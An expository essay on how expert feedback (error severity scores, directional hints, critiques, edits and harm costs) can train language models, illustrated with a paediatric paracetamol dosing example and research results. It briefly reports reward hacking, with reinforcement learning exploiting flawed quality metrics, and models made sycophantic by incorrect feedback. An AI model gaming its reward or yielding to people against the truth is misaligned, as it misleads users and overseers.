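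The table suggests that the change came mostly from the raters' expertise rather than from error marking. Professionals who gave a single number from 0 to 6, without marking errors, produced almost the same ranking as professionals who marked them, while crowd workers using the same scale did not. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) offers a reason for the crowd workers' poor results: the studies that had supported using them tested older systems, and their findings may not carry over to better ones.

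Marking errors seems to help distinguish systems of similar quality. Freitag and colleagues point to two Chinese-English systems that were 0.04 apart in the professionals' ratings and, according to their table of scores, 0.29 apart under MQM. But the scales differ, and as a share of the gap between the best and worst versions, the differences are 9% and 12%, a small improvement. *Error Span Annotation* has better evidence, because scalar ratings there left many systems in one indistinguishable group and MQM separated them.

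On single segments, the professionals' ratings and their MQM scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of about 0.5. This matters more to a trainer than the averages do, because a trainer rewards one answer at a time and averages over thousands of segments can hide a lot of disagreement.

### Turning severity into reward

In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained translation models directly on error severity. They used xCOMET, an automatic evaluator that predicts where errors are and how severe each one is. A "severity map" converts each severity level into a number, and every word in an error span receives that number as its reward. The trainer then updates the policy token by token.

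On English-German news and other text from 2024, the word-level method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on COMET22, an automatic quality metric, to 74.7. The whole-translation method, which trains with a single xCOMET score per translation, reached 72.7, and ordinary fine-tuning reached 72.2. The advantage was less clear in human ratings. On 200 short passages, two professional translators gave the word-level and whole-translation methods about the same marks (66.9 and 66.8 from one, 56.1 and 57.6 from the other). On a second set with longer passages, the word-level method led by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale.

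This comparison changes two things at once, because word-level rewards contain the error's location as well as its severity. A further experiment on English-French bears more directly on severity. It kept the word-level rewards and changed only the map:

| Severity map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
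| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Custom, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The fine-tuned model scored 86.01 before this training, and only the custom map improved on that. The standard MQM weights did no better than ignoring severity. Ramos and colleagues attribute the custom map's success to its gradual steps between levels, since abrupt jumps in reward can destabilise training. That explains why the steep maps failed, but not why the reversed custom map, which has steps of the same sizes, gained nothing.

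The custom map also puts its largest step between correct text and minor errors, and its smallest between major and critical ones, so any benefit doesn't come from punishing severe errors especially hard. A cleaner test would compare it with a map such as 8, 2, 2, 2, which has similar rewards but gives all errors the same reward. The experiment didn't include such a map. I read the table as evidence that the choice of numbers matters a great deal, but as weak evidence that severity matters.

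Severity labels from people avoid one source of error, the automatic evaluator. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, fine-tuned models on about 59,000 translations that professionals had already marked for WMT. Part of their motivation was that many systems in the 2024 competition surpassed the human reference translations, so good examples to imitate were running out. For each error span, their method adds the loss

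$$-|w| \log(1 - p_{\text{span}})$$

where $p_{\text{span}}$ is the probability that the policy gives to the faulty words and $|w|$ is the severity weight: 0.1, 1 or 5. If the policy gives an error a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 for an ordinary minor error and 3.47 for a major one. Correct words before the first error count as examples to imitate, and the method ignores correct words after it.

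The researchers compared this with direct preference optimization on pairs built from the same labels, where the chosen translation was the one with the lower penalty. On English-German, the span method scored 2.94 on an automatic error metric and direct preference optimization scored 3.79 (lower is better). On Chinese-English, the two methods tied on that metric, but the span method was well ahead on another. The researchers never removed the severity weights to measure their effect. In the English-German breakdown, penalising error spans improved the score by 0.16, and ignoring the text after an error improved it by 0.38.

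Google has since used this approach in its open translation models, described in the *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026). It trained them with several rewards at once, including one from an automatic MQM marker that scores individual tokens with the standard weights. Professional translators then used MQM to compare the largest model with Gemma 3, the general model it started from. Scores improved in seven of ten language pairs, stayed about level in two and got worse in Japanese-English, from 11.6 to 13.4, because the model mistranslated more names. This shows that severity rewards can be part of successful training, but we don't know how much they contributed, because Google didn't report a version without them and the models also went through extra fine-tuning.

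Automatic severity marking is still unreliable. In *Beyond Prompts*, one established evaluator found 20% of the errors that people had marked, and 40% of the severe ones. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects cases in which a learned quality metric gives bad translations good scores, and reports that reinforcement learning exploits such failures.

### Do people compare more reliably than they rate?

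The usual objection to collecting magnitudes is that people are bad at giving them. Two physicians may agree that answer B is better than answer A, yet one may rate B a 4 and the other a 2. Casper and colleagues accept much of this objection, noting that numerical ratings take more effort than comparisons and vary more between annotators.

Some recent evidence supports the objection. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, annotators who compared items had correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 with the group's overall ranking, against 0.71 to 0.87 for those who rated items singly. The raters also used the scale very differently, with average scores from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5 and shares of extreme scores (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons more consistent than ratings, though it had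 only eight participants.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, got a different result for translation. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance:

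| | Ratings | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between people | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| The same, after adjusting each rater's scale | 0.28 | not applicable |
| A person's agreement with their own earlier answers | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Comparisons did better only on self-consistency, and that difference was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The adjusted ratings also made better training data. A reward model fitted to them tracked translation quality more closely than a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the comparisons.

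Comparisons of language-model answers are not very reliable in absolute terms either. *Aya Model* (2024) reports that when people repeated comparisons on 100 prompts, the two rounds agreed 67.4% of the time. Even perfectly reliable comparisons would leave out the size of the error.

One way to make magnitudes more consistent is to anchor the scale by describing what its points mean. On the 0-to-6 scale that Freitag and colleagues used, for example, 4 means that the translation keeps most of the meaning with few grammar mistakes, and 2 means that it misses significant parts. Anchors make two people more likely to mean the same thing by a 4, but they don't make the steps between points equal.

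Another way is to correct for each expert's habits afterwards. Suppose expert $i$ gives answer $j$ an error score of

$$s_{ij} = a_i + b_i m_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the true magnitude, $a_i$ is the expert's general strictness, $b_i$ is how widely they spread their scores, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. Subtracting each expert's average score and dividing by their standard deviation largely removes $a_i$ and $b_i$. This is the adjustment that raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.28 in the translation study. It assumes that the experts saw answers of similar quality. If one physician reviewed only dangerous answers and another only good ones, both would end up with an average of zero, and the adjustment would erase a real difference. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, cite earlier work showing that normalising scores in the wrong setting does harm.

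A trainer can also ask for the difference between two answers. When one expert scores both, $a_i$ cancels and leaves $b_i(m_j - m_k)$ plus noise. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people moved a slider to show how much they preferred one option, and they caution that this method requires a more elaborate model of each person. That makes sense because $b_i$ remains. The slider as described also measures preference strength, so to get magnitude, the question would have to name the quality, as in "how much further from the right dose is A than B?"

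Scoring answers side by side may change what people judge as well as how consistently they judge it. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers from 1 to 7, either singly or two at a time. The rankings implied by the two sets of ratings disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, compared with the 64% expected from unrelated ratings if a fifth of the pairs were ties. The researchers suggest that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together, which is another reason for the question to name the quality being judged.

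Much of the inconsistency in marked errors arises because translators miss errors, which adjusting the scale can't fix. Riley and colleagues had professional translators go over MQM annotations a second time. Translators reviewing their own work deleted about 10% of the errors they had marked, but added 30% more in Chinese-English and 41% more in English-German. Before the second pass, two translators' scores agreed on which of two translations was better, or that they were equal, about 53% of the time in Chinese-English and 57% in English-German. When both sets of annotations had a second pass, agreement rose to about 57% and 65%.

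## Direction of the fix: what should change

If the policy recommends 330 mg and the physician records only a dosing error of 30 mg, the right dose could be 300 mg or 360 mg. The physician also has to record the direction of the fix, meaning the change that would improve the answer.

*The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) uses coffee to explain directional feedback. A customer who complains that the coffee is too hot gives *directional feedback*, because the barista knows to make it cooler. A customer who complains that the temperature isn't right gives *non-directional feedback*, because the barista knows the problem isn't the roast or the sweetness, but not whether to heat the coffee or cool it. A score of 4 out of 10 identifies neither the attribute to change nor the direction.

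The error category often makes the direction of the fix clear, as it does for a misspelling. Stating the direction helps most when an answer can err in either direction, as with a dose, the length of an explanation or the confidence of a claim. If the physician marks a sentence only as "wrong level of confidence", the trainer can't tell whether the policy should hedge more or less, and a wrong guess will make the answers worse.

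### The gradient analogy and its limits

Nie and colleagues borrow the term from numerical optimisation. Suppose the loss for recommending a dose $d$ is $L(d) = (d - 300)^2$, which is zero at the right dose. Its derivative is $2(d - 300)$. At 330 mg the derivative is +60, so the loss rises as the dose rises, and the dose should come down. At 270 mg it is −60, and the dose should go up. Gradient descent repeats the update

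$$d_{k+1} = d_k - t \cdot L'(d_k)$$

where $t$ is the step size. Starting from 330 mg, a step size of 0.1 gives 324 mg and a step size of 0.5 gives exactly 300 mg. A step size of 1 gives 270 mg, then 330 mg again, and so on forever. Without the derivative, an optimiser has to try different doses and compare their scores, which is usually much slower when there are many quantities to adjust.

"Too high" works like the sign of a derivative. The analogy is weaker for step size, because the caution in a paragraph can't be reduced by an exact amount. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a change to a text is at best a matter of human intuition and at worst arbitrary. A model told that its answer is "too cautious" must therefore decide how much to change, and it may go from hedging every sentence to hedging none. Small changes to a text also don't always improve it. If an answer gives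 the dose as 3,000 mg in two places, correcting only one leaves the parent with two contradictory doses.

In their 2023 experiment, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tried to find the two numbers that minimise a hidden function. The researchers used four standard test functions (Booth, McCormick, Rosenbrock and six-hump camel) and avoided any with a minimum at (0, 0), because the models tended to guess that point straight away. After each guess, the model received the function's value. In some runs it also received the derivatives (directional feedback) or the name of the number to change (non-directional feedback). Each condition had ten trials of up to ten steps.

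GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both searched better with feedback. True directional feedback was more useful than suggestions the model generated from its own past guesses, and those suggestions were clearly better than no feedback. The researchers add that the stronger model can improve more even when the feedback contains less information. With feedback, the final guesses were about as close to the minimum as those of ordinary gradient descent. GPT-4 ended up further from the minimum than GPT-3.5, possibly because both models chose their own step sizes and had only ten steps.

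This is early evidence, from a toy problem and models that are now old. A derivative gives the steepness of a slope as well as its direction, so the experiment probably overstates the value of feedback such as "too high", which gives only a direction. The models also used the feedback within a conversation and were not trained on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on it would improve a policy.

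### How much of the fix the expert supplies

Experts can supply anything from a nudge to a complete replacement. Here are some ways to respond to answer A, which recommended 3,000 mg:

| Form | What the physician provides | What the policy still has to work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2 out of 10 | What is wrong and how to mend it |
| Non-directional hint | "Check the dose" | Whether the dose is too high or too low |
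| Directional hint | "The dose is too high" | The right dose |
| Critique | "The dose is ten times too high. Multiply the weight by 15 mg" | The corrected text |
| Edit | 3,000 changed to 300, with the rest left alone | Why 3,000 was wrong |
| Demonstration | A new answer written from scratch | Which differences matter, and why |

A critique is written feedback that explains what is wrong and may include a way to fix it. Different forms of feedback take experts different amounts of time.

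As the last column of the table shows, a form of feedback does not always contain everything in the forms above it. The edit has the right number but no reason, while the critique has a rule that the policy could use for other children. The critiques in *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which studies written feedback on mathematical solutions, differ in a similar way. One kind only states that the solution is incorrect. Another adds the true answer, such as 7/25. A third is a step-by-step evaluation, written by a model, that ends in a verdict. This evaluation can locate the mistake, which the true answer alone does not do, but it may not give the true answer.

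### What an edit isolates

An edit also gives the trainer an unusually clean comparison, because the chosen answer (the edited version) and the rejected answer (the original) differ only where the expert made changes.

To see why this helps, split answer A into a shared opening $p$, the dose, and a shared ending $s$. The dose is $a$ (300 mg) in the edited answer $y_c$ and $b$ (3,000 mg) in the original $y_r$. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the successive pieces, so

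$$\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi(y_r \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x,p)}{\pi(b \mid x,p)} + \log\frac{\pi(s \mid x,p,a)}{\pi(s \mid x,p,b)}$$

The opening appears in both answers and cancels out. This leaves how much more likely 300 is than 3,000 under the policy, plus a usually small term for how well the ending follows each dose. Direct preference optimization trains on this quantity (relative to its value for the starting model), so nearly all of the training signal applies to the dose.

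By contrast, when the policy writes two answers separately, the physician may prefer the one with the right dose, but that answer may also be shorter and open with a kind word to the parent. That pair alone doesn't show whether a reward model should reward the dose, the brevity or the kindness. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by having a model fix one disliked passage at a time.

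A pair of answers that differ by a single change still doesn't include the reason for the change. Replacing 3,000 mg with 300 mg is consistent with the rule "smaller doses are better". If the physician also corrects an answer that recommended 30 mg by raising the dose, the two edits together are inconsistent with that rule.

### Critiques and edits on a large scale

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected critiques and edits from more than 7,000 people for the chipmaker NVIDIA. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was. Those who judged science and programming answers needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer. Other annotators then edited answers according to the critiques. The researchers left out answers that most annotators had called perfect, because they had nothing to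 fix, and answers that most had called unhelpful, because they needed rewriting from scratch.

The data include critiques of about 82,000 answers and edits of about 14,500. A smaller set of 3,274 answers pairs each good edit with a bad edit of the same answer. Bad edits were common early on, when editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. The researchers also paired good edits with the unchanged originals.

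These edits are less targeted than the one in the dosing example. Each followed 2.3 critiques on average, and edits to programming answers added 782 characters, probably in part because editors inserted comments and handled extra cases. A trainer who compares such an edit with its original learns only that the changes were good as a whole.

Wang and colleagues used the data to train one model to write critiques and another to apply them. They then added the two models to an existing chatbot, which wrote the first drafts. The table gives scores on two automatic benchmarks, Arena Hard, which has difficult requests, and AlpacaEval, which has simpler ones:

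| System | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First draft | 85.0 | 57.6 |
| Edited without a critique | 84.5 | 67.4 |
| Edited with critiques | 86.4 | 64.4 |
| Edited with critiques, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 | 62.8 |

The editing model did better without critiques on the simpler requests. On the difficult ones, editing without a critique was no better than leaving the draft alone, and critiques raised the score by 1.9 points. The researchers conclude that targeted feedback matters for hard tasks. That is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly, because each Arena Hard score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way.

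Before reinforcement learning, the editing model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the critique clearly identified what to improve. Human editors keep most of the original words, so a model that learns to predict edits word by word can do well by copying. Reinforcement learning on the good-edit pairs stopped this. The critique model often described an answer's quality without suggesting any improvement. The researchers therefore generated more critiques and favoured those containing words such as "however", "lack" and "improve". This raised the number of useful critiques per answer from about 2 to 16, and the Arena Hard score rose from 87.0 to 89.0.

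In a small human test of a scaled-up version of the system, annotators preferred it to the chatbot alone on 16 requests and preferred the chatbot on 7, with 21 ties. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

All of this improves an answer after the policy has written it. Wang and colleagues also trained models to imitate the system's final answers on the first try. One model's Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but the answers it imitated had started as drafts by the stronger chatbot, which scored 85.0 without editing. Training that chatbot on its own improved answers is a fairer test, and it raised the chatbot's score to 88.4. Even this gain includes the benefit of picking the best of several edited drafts.

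### From a critique to a better first answer

A parent who asks a model about paracetamol at two in the morning has no physician to critique the reply. The trainer therefore has to use critiques written during training to improve the model's first answers.

An early method, imitation learning from language feedback, appeared in 2023. A person critiques the model's answer, the model writes several revisions, and the trainer picks the one that best follows the critique. The trainer then fine-tunes the model to produce that revision in response to the original prompt, without including the critique in the training data.

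Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, arrange training methods by how much of the written feedback they keep. Some later methods, such as ALT, keep the critique in the training data, so the model learns how a given criticism maps to a given correction. Others use feedback to filter answers or score individual steps. Ordinary preference training keeps the least, with one number for each comparison.

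Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, aim directly at the first answer. Their training loop starts like this:

1. The policy answers the prompt $x_0$ with a first attempt $y_0$.
2. A critic writes a critique $c_0$ of that attempt.
3. The policy reads the prompt, its attempt and the critique, and writes a revision $y_1$.
4. A checker or a judge scores both attempts.

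Ordinary reinforcement learning on the whole exchange can teach the policy to use critiques well without improving its first attempts. Song and colleagues propose two remedies.

Their *self-distillation* method trains the policy to give the revision in response to the original prompt, as if it had never needed the critique. The update follows

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A \, \nabla \log \pi(y_1 \mid x_0)\big], \qquad A = R(x_0, y_1) - \bar{R}_0$$

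where $R(x_0, y_1)$ is the revision's score and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average score of the first attempts at that prompt. As usual, an answer that beats the average becomes more likely, but here the choice of average matters. Suppose one of four first attempts is right, and all four revisions are. Compared with the average revision, each revision scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the policy learns nothing. Compared with the average first attempt, each scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

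Imitation learning from language feedback is close to a special case in which the trainer copies successful revisions and ignores failed ones. This version did worse in their tests, they think because it lacks the comparison with an average.

*Feedback modelling* instead trains the policy to predict the critique from the prompt and its own attempt, by adding the loss $-\log \pi(c_0 \mid x_0, y_0)$ to the usual reinforcement learning. Predicting critiques can improve answers because the same parameters produce both, and a policy that can predict "the dose is ten times too high" has learned something about doses. The policy can also learn from failed attempts, since each one comes with a critique. On one kind of puzzle, the starting model succeeded about once in 1,000 tries, so a trainer with only rewards would rarely have a success to learn from.

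The table shows how often the policy was right on its first attempt, without a critique. The reward-only columns use GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

| Task | Before training | Reward only, one attempt | Reward only, with critique and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
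| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Shortest Path | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH500 | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |

Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about people who always tell the truth or always lie, and MATH500 is a set of competition math problems. On three of the four tasks, showing the policy critiques without either remedy did not improve its first attempts. Binary Matrix is a striking exception, which weakens Song and colleagues' general claim that ordinary training with critiques does little to improve first attempts.

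To check whether the content of the critiques mattered, the researchers replaced each one with a sentence stating only whether the attempt was correct. Self-distillation then did worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The critiques therefore contained something useful beyond the verdict, but it could have been the location of the error, the kind of error, the direction of the fix, or a combination of these. An experiment on direction alone would compare feedback such as "the dose is wrong" with "the dose is too high".

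A further caveat is that the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, while the policy had 8 billion. A critic that can solve the puzzle may put much of the solution into its critique, in which case the policy is partly learning to imitate a larger model. A physician also knows more than the policy and may give away solutions in the same way. But physicians would write far fewer critiques, and Song and colleagues expect real-world feedback to be noisier and to need filtering.

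### Rereading instead of rewriting

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses neither the larger critic nor the revision. Given the feedback, the policy processes its first attempt again and recalculates the probability of each next token. The trainer then moves the policy's original probabilities towards the recalculated ones.

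In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. The policy writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which is correct, but then the feedback arrives: "Don't include n." With that in view, the policy finds the "+ 1" much less likely and the rest of the code about as likely as before. The training signal for a possible token $\hat{y}_t$ is

$$A_t(\hat{y}_t) = \log \frac{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(\hat{y}_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

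where $f$ is the feedback and $y_{<t}$ is the attempt up to that point. If the probability of "+" fell from 90% to 9%, its signal would be $\log 0.1$, or about −2.3. A token whose probability didn't change would get 0. GRPO would give every token in the attempt the same signal, so SDPO also deals with the problem of locating the error.

The main test used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with feedback such as a division-by-zero error, its line number and the input that caused it. When the policy had already solved a problem in another attempt, it also received that solution. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at 27.9% reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Fine-tuning on successful revisions, in the style of the 2023 method, reached 42.7%.

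Hübotter and colleagues also varied what the policy saw when it reread its attempt, and measured accuracy at an earlier point in training:

| Feedback in view | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- |
| Program output, such as error messages | 39.9% |
| One of the policy's own correct solutions | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus a separate copy of the first attempt | 44.5% |

An error message is roughly a critique without the fix, and a correct solution is a demonstration. Each contains information the other lacks, which is consistent with the gain from combining them. Adding the first attempt made the policy more likely to repeat it, rather like the editing model that returned drafts unchanged.

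The experiment most relevant to direction used problems that the model could almost never solve. The researchers ran SDPO on one problem at a time and allowed 2,750 attempts. On the nine hardest problems, it found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation in which the feedback accumulated. For most of the hard problems, the model's initial success rate was zero even right after it read feedback, so there was no successful revision to copy. The feedback still shifted the model's probabilities in a useful direction, and many small shifts eventually led to a solution.

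SDPO depends on the policy's ability to interpret feedback. It did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its advantage over GRPO grew with model size. The feedback in these tests came from running code, which reports failures accurately. Hübotter and colleagues leave open whether the method works for open-ended writing, where most expert feedback would apply.

### Several fixes, wrong fixes and narrow fixes

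More than one change could improve an answer. Answer C lacked a warning about the daily limit, which could be added as a sentence at the end, a bold line at the top or a timetable of doses. A physician who edits the answer has to choose one, and the trainer will make that version more likely than equally good alternatives. A critique such as "warn about the daily limit" leaves the choice open.

Combining two correct fixes can also produce a wrong answer. Suppose one physician changes answer A to "12.5 ml of the 120 mg/5 ml liquid" and another changes it to "6 ml of the 250 mg/5 ml liquid". Both give 300 mg. A policy that learned the volumes and the strengths but not how they go together might recommend 12.5 ml of the stronger liquid, which is 625 mg. The midpoint between two acceptable numerical doses is usually acceptable too, but a mixture of two acceptable written answers may not be.

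A more serious problem is that an expert may correctly reject an answer but supply the wrong fix, and the more of the fix the expert supplies, the more room there is for error. A physician in a hurry could correctly reject a dose of 3,000 mg and type 30 mg in its place. The label "unacceptable" would still be true, but the edit would teach the policy to underdose.

*Critique-RL* (2025), which trains models to write critiques, includes a case of this kind, in which a poor suggestion led from one wrong answer to another. It also reports that, of 600 critiques that led to a correct revision, 96.2% had judged the original answer correctly. The other 23 or so had misjudged it, so a successful revision is imperfect evidence that the critique was sound. Since the sample contained only successes, it can't show how often critiques mislead.

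There is little evidence on policies trained with faulty critiques. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained to follow critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately. They cite earlier work in which incorrect feedback made models sycophantic, meaning that they gave in to the person at the expense of the truth. Hübotter and colleagues say that a policy may be unable to learn from misleading feedback. A direct test would reverse the direction of a known share of critiques, changing "too high" to "too low", and measure how quickly the policy got worse.

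In Song and colleagues' self-distillation, a false critique that leads to a wrong revision does little harm if a checker catches the error, because the low score makes that revision less likely. This protection works well for puzzles but poorly for medical advice, where no program can check the revision. Feedback modelling trains the policy to predict false critiques as readily as true ones. In SDPO, the training signal comes from the feedback itself. Hübotter and colleagues tried mixing in the ordinary GRPO signal, which helped their smallest model but slightly reduced accuracy in larger ones. Their feedback was accurate, however, and a mixture might do better with unreliable critics.

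Another safeguard is to ask several experts. Wang and colleagues noticed that when one annotator disagreed sharply with the others, the outlier tended to be mistaken, so they kept only the three critiques that agreed most. That rule suits general requests, but it could be dangerous in medicine, where the outlier may be the only specialist who spotted the problem.

Finally, a correct fix can be too narrow. If the physician changes 3,000 mg to 300 mg, the policy may learn to recommend 300 mg for children in general, which is twice the calculated dose for a child of 10 kg. The results on learning from critiques give some reason for concern. Feedback modelling raised accuracy over reward alone by 51 percentage points on Knights and Knaves, but by only 4 on MATH500. Song and colleagues suggest that gains are larger where the test resembles the training problems. They saw a similar pattern in creative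 writing, where self-distillation on stories added about 2 points out of 10 on a story-writing test and 0.8 on a broader one.

An expert can help a fix generalize by stating the rule behind it, such as "multiply the weight by 15 mg", or by correcting answers for children of several weights. The trainer can then test the policy on a weight that appeared in none of the corrections. If the policy recommends 300 mg for a 14 kg child instead of 210 mg, it has learned a specific correction but not the rule.

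## Stakes: what the error would cost

The stakes of an error are the harm one occurrence would do if someone acted on the answer. That harm can be an average over the possible outcomes. If 1 in 500 parents who follow answer C, which lacks the warning about the daily limit, would give a harmful overdose, the stakes of the omission are one five-hundredth of the harm from that overdose. The expert should ignore how often the policy leaves the warning out, which is a separate quantity.

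An expert's harm scores should leave out how often an error occurs because the trainer already counts that. If the training prompts mirror real use, common questions appear more often and have more influence on the average loss. Suppose that on 10,000 prompts the policy makes a trivial error 100 times, with a harm of 1 each time, and a serious error once, with a harm of 50. The totals are 100 and 50, so the trivial error does twice as much harm overall. If the expert multiplies each score by the error's frequency before reporting it, the scores become 100 and 50, and the trainer's totals become 10,000 and 50. The trivial error now looks 200 times as important as the serious one.

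Trainers sometimes change the mix of prompts on purpose, for instance by adding questions written to provoke dangerous answers. Somebody then has to correct for how often such questions come up in real use. The trainer can do this from usage logs, which an expert reading one answer at a time doesn't have.

A smaller error can also do more harm than a larger one. If an unnecessary phone call to a pharmacist does 1 unit of harm, overstating the Eiffel Tower's height tenfold might do 0.1 units, and overstating the dose of a risky heart drug by 20% might do 50. A penalty proportional to the size of the error would be 45 times as large for the height error (900% against 20%), although the dosing error does 500 times as much harm. Even if the policy made 400 height errors for every dosing error, the dosing errors would still do more harm in total.

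### Why the expert must convey two costs

Consider a patient who describes a symptom that is usually harmless. The policy can reassure the patient or refer them to a doctor. Wrongly reassuring someone who is ill costs 20, needlessly referring someone who is well costs 1, and the right decision costs nothing extra. If the chance of illness is $p$, reassurance has an expected cost of $20p$ and referral has an expected cost of $1-p$. Referral is better when

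$$20p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

With other costs, the threshold is

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{refer}}}{c_{\text{refer}} + c_{\text{miss}}}$$

where $c_{\text{refer}}$ is the cost of a needless referral and $c_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of a missed illness. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 are ill, reassuring everyone costs 1,000 and referring everyone costs 950. If only 40 are ill, the costs are 800 and 960, and reassurance wins.

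An expert who reports only that a missed illness costs 20 hasn't settled anything. If the referral means an unpleasant procedure that costs 5, the threshold rises to 20%, and if it costs 20, the threshold is 50%. The trainer needs both costs, and a single accuracy figure contains neither. Here are three policies on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill:

| Policy | Ill but reassured | Well but referred | Accuracy | Total cost |
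| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reassures everyone | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Refers the ill and 50 others | 0 | 50 | 95% | 50 |
| Refers the ill and 150 others | 0 | 150 | 85% | 150 |

The first two policies are equally accurate, and one costs 20 times as much as the other. The third is the least accurate, but it is far better than the first. A trainer who rewards accuracy alone would teach the policy to refer only above a 50% chance of illness. At 30%, it would reassure the patient at an expected cost of 6, when a referral would cost 0.7. (All this assumes that the policy's estimate of $p$ is about right.)

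In practice, experts can rate both the harm of taking an inappropriate action and the harm of omitting an appropriate one. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), 29 board-certified physicians rated 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in 100 cases drawn from real written consultations between doctors. Their scale covered both kinds of harm and used severity definitions from the World Health Organization. Ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

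The researchers then tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Following the recommendations could have led to severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, so a physician who marked only what was wrong in the text would have missed most of them. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so refusing to answer doesn't make a policy safe.

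*IatroBench* (2026) found the same imbalance in six models. Their average scores for harm by omission ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for harm from what they recommended. Opus, an Anthropic model, assigned the scores. It was also one of the six and had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of models is somewhat suspect. The gap between the two kinds of harm is less doubtful because it appeared in all six.

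### HealthBench: physicians put points on criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a prominent attempt to have experts attach numbers to what matters in an answer. It has 5,000 health conversations, and according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do.

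A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the total of the positive points on offer, and the benchmark result is the average over conversations. A physician might write this rubric (a list of criteria with points) for the paracetamol question:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Gives the dose as 300 mg | +10 |
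| Warns against more than four doses in 24 hours | +7 |
| Says to count every product that contains paracetamol | +3 |
| Recommends more than the daily maximum in one dose | −10 |

Answer A, which contains the tenfold overdose, gets 7 + 3 − 10 = 0 out of 20. Answer C, which omits the warning, gets 10. Answers B and D both get the full 20, because no criterion covers spelling or false certainty.

Points record stakes imperfectly. In whole numbers, the heaviest penalty can be only ten times the lightest, so the scale can't represent the referral example, where one error is 20 times as bad as the other. Physicians also give points for things like clear wording, and those points are better described as measuring importance than how bad an error would be.

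The evidence on agreement instead concerns whether a given answer meets a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. In the paper's own analysis of 29,511 cases, each judged by two to five physicians, the judges split in 22.5%. This level of agreement is less impressive after allowing for chance, because physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people doing so at random would agree in about 65% of cases.

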